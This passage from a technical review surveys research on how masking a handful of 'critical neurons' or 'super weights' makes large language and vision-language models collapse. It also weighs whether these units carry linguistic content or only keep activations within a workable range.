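| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Llama 3 models choose from about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The two damaged Llama models had even higher perplexities, which means they gave high probability to wrong tokens. Three damaged models with 70 billion weights or more scored zero on all seven benchmarks the researchers tried. When asked for the capital of France, the damaged Llama-3.3-70B answered with a row of backslashes.

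The number of neurons needed doesn't rise steadily with model size. Three were enough in the largest Qwen model, but the 32-billion-weight version needed 45, and the damage was far milder. Masking up to 1,000 neurons in that version never raised its perplexity a hundredfold, so "collapse" fairly describes most of the 21 results, but not all.

Qin and colleagues report that the 72-billion-weight model has over 1.1 billion neurons, which makes three a tiny fraction. That count is surprisingly high, because the layer sizes that Lu and colleagues give for a model with 7 billion weights imply 32 × 11,008, or about 352,000, feed-forward neurons, and a model ten times larger should have a few million. The number of neurons needed is more informative than the fraction.

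The same neurons ranked highest for every text of at least ten tokens that the researchers tried, including English biographies and Chinese encyclopedia entries. Shorter texts gave unstable results. Masking the neurons found in one version of a model also broke related versions with different later training when the same neurons were masked there, so the models' dependence on them probably arises early in training.

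### Sudden collapse

Masking any one of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B barely raised perplexity, from 17.9 to at most 18.5. Masking three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9, depending on which three, and masking all four raised it to nearly 1.6 million. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, with a perplexity of at most 30.2 after masking any three of its four critical neurons and about 387,000 after masking all four.

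The figures look more like evidence of redundancy than of interdependence, since whichever neuron remained was enough to keep the model working. Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but removing one neuron from such a circuit should disable the rest.

Their positions are also unusual, with most in the first or last few layers and most in the down-projection. The down-projection is the final step of a feed-forward block, and it combines the block's thousands of neurons into the numbers that the block adds to the token's list. A "neuron" of the down-projection seems to mean one of these output numbers, not a feed-forward neuron in the narrower sense used so far. Setting it to zero stops the block from changing one entry of the list.

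As controls, the researchers masked random neurons, the most active neurons and those with the largest gradients. Masking even 1,000 of these did far less damage than masking the few critical ones. Masking the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in an earlier step of the feed-forward blocks raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B to 307, which is serious but far below the 1.6 million caused by masking the critical neurons.

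### Vision-language models

Lu and colleagues found similar neurons in models that answer questions about pictures. These models have a vision encoder, a component that converts its output into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. The researchers tested two models with about 7 billion weights, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, on pictures of ten kinds of object. They ranked neurons by

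importance = activation × gradientᵃ

using absolute values, averaged over the pictures. With a = 0, only the activation counts, and with a = 1 both count fully.

In LLaVA, masking four outputs of the down-projection was enough to make the model collapse, and the same four caused it for all ten kinds of object. Two were in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32, counting from zero. With these masked, the model also failed on text without pictures. Masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

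Five neurons in an earlier step of LLaVA's feed-forward blocks, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, were also enough. The down-projection therefore isn't always the only weak point, although Qin and colleagues had found no such small sets in that earlier step in the models they compared.

When the visual parts were damaged, the models still wrote fluently but described the wrong things. In LLaVA, this took the loss of at least 17% of the vision encoder's neurons, or 61% of those in the connecting component. In InstructBLIP, losing only 0.3% to 1.6% of the connecting component's neurons was enough.

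InstructBLIP needed between 1,000 and 14,400 masked down-projection outputs before its language collapsed, which suggests that it is much more robust than LLaVA, though the difference may come partly from the ranking, because Lu and colleagues used a = 0 for LLaVA and a = 1 for InstructBLIP. The critical neurons in InstructBLIP could have high activations but small gradients, which would put them far down its list. Ranking both models both ways would settle this. The researchers acknowledge that their method finds sets large enough to cause collapse, but not necessarily the smallest ones.

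### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero could break some models, raising perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reducing accuracy on multiple-choice tasks to the level of guessing. They call such a weight a super weight. Wesel (2025) gives an example from Llama-7B, which completes "my favorite condiment is" with "mustard" when intact and with meaningless symbols when its super weight is set to zero.

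Removing a weight cuts one connection between two units, while ablating a neuron removes everything it passes on. Super weights are mostly in the down-projection, where each weight connects one feed-forward neuron to one entry of the block's output. If the neuron has an activation of 500 and the weight is 2, the connection adds 1,000 to that entry. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, calls the resulting large values "super activations" and suggests accounting for these weights when compressing a model.

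Yu and colleagues located super weights by running one input through a model and looking for spikes in the activations. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues checked whether the result depends on the input. In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples, and the next most consistent position did so on only 63%.

They also repeated the ablation in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published.

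| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on science questions (chance about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The replication succeeded in all five. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy because the test only required it to rank four given answers, which a model can sometimes do even when it can no longer write.

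In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights and measured no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but they chose the weights by size, not by the spikes they cause. The result therefore shows only that a large weight needn't be critical, and the five models may still have super weights. Qin and colleagues found between 4 and 11 critical neurons in a set of models that includes three of these five, or close variants.

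Most published evidence is on dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models contain many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that these models depend heavily on a very small number of experts. This is similar to dependence on a few neurons, but the units are larger because each expert contains many neurons.

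### Training the critical weights

Because a few weights matter so much, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only those "super weights" could adapt OLMo-1B efficiently. Training between 100 and 8,192 of them, with everything else frozen, reduced the model's accuracy on the science questions from 60.65% to about 25%. Training the neighbouring weights as well didn't help.

Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64.18%, so the small number of weights wasn't the problem. LoRA, which makes small coordinated changes to whole layers, reached 68.77% in those layers. The random-weight test used only one seed, but the seed alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points.

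Most of the trained "super weights" were probably just large weights, because the published list contains only two for OLMo-1B and the researchers picked the thousands of others by size. The failed experiment therefore tested training the largest weights in isolation. Even so, it adds to the evidence from Hase and colleagues' work on facts that the parts a model depends on most can be poor places to change it.

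### Linguistic content or a workable range

Removing critical neurons might break a language model because they carry information about the text that the model can't do without. Or the neurons might carry no such information, and instead keep activations within the range that later layers can handle.

A test by Qin and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations. They multiplied the critical neurons' activations by various factors and measured perplexity to check that zeroing was the most harmful intervention.

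| Activations multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.9 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than reducing them to 30%, so their size seems to matter much more than their sign. If these neurons carried linguistic content, with high values meaning one thing and low values another, reversing the sign should have done serious harm.

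Normalisation, the rescaling behind part of self-repair, could produce this pattern. These models also apply it before each block, dividing a token's list of numbers by their root mean square, which doesn't depend on their signs. In the list (100, 1, 1, 1), the root mean square is about 50, so each 1 becomes 0.02. Changing the 100 to −100 leaves the 1s at 0.02, and halving the 100 raises them only to 0.04. Setting the 100 to 0 raises them to about 1.15, nearly 60 times the original 0.02.

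Qin and colleagues argue against a numerical explanation, because the collapse was the same at three levels of precision and no values overflowed. This rules out rounding errors, but an activation can be far outside its normal range without overflowing. They also report that a measure of normalisation did not change in any layer. An exact zero is hard to interpret when the output had changed so much. If they measured the size of the lists after normalisation, it would stay nearly constant anyway. Removing the normalisation step from one layer at a time didn't prevent the collapse, but all the other layers still had theirs.

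Related work supports the range explanation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) studied a few extremely large activations that occur at fixed places in a model and hardly vary with the input. Setting them to zero ruined the model, but setting them to their mean left perplexity almost unchanged, so the model needed the large values but not any text-specific information in them. Since Yu and colleagues traced such activations back to super weights, super weights probably matter for the same reason.

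The same may be true of many critical neurons, because they are also mostly in the down-projection. Massive activations appear in an early layer and shrink near the end. This would fit the critical neurons in layers 1 and 30 of LLaVA if those in layer 1 create the large values and those in layer 30 help remove them, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

The missing control is to replace each critical neuron's activation with its mean, as in the register token experiment. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report doing this. Researchers would have to compute a separate mean for each token position, because massive activations often occur only at the first token.

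If the model still produces normal text with these means in place, it depends on the neurons having their usual values, not on the information they carry about a particular text. If it collapses, the next step would be resample ablation, which replaces the neurons' values with those from the same positions in other texts. If the model collapsed again, that would be much better evidence that the neurons carry linguistic content.
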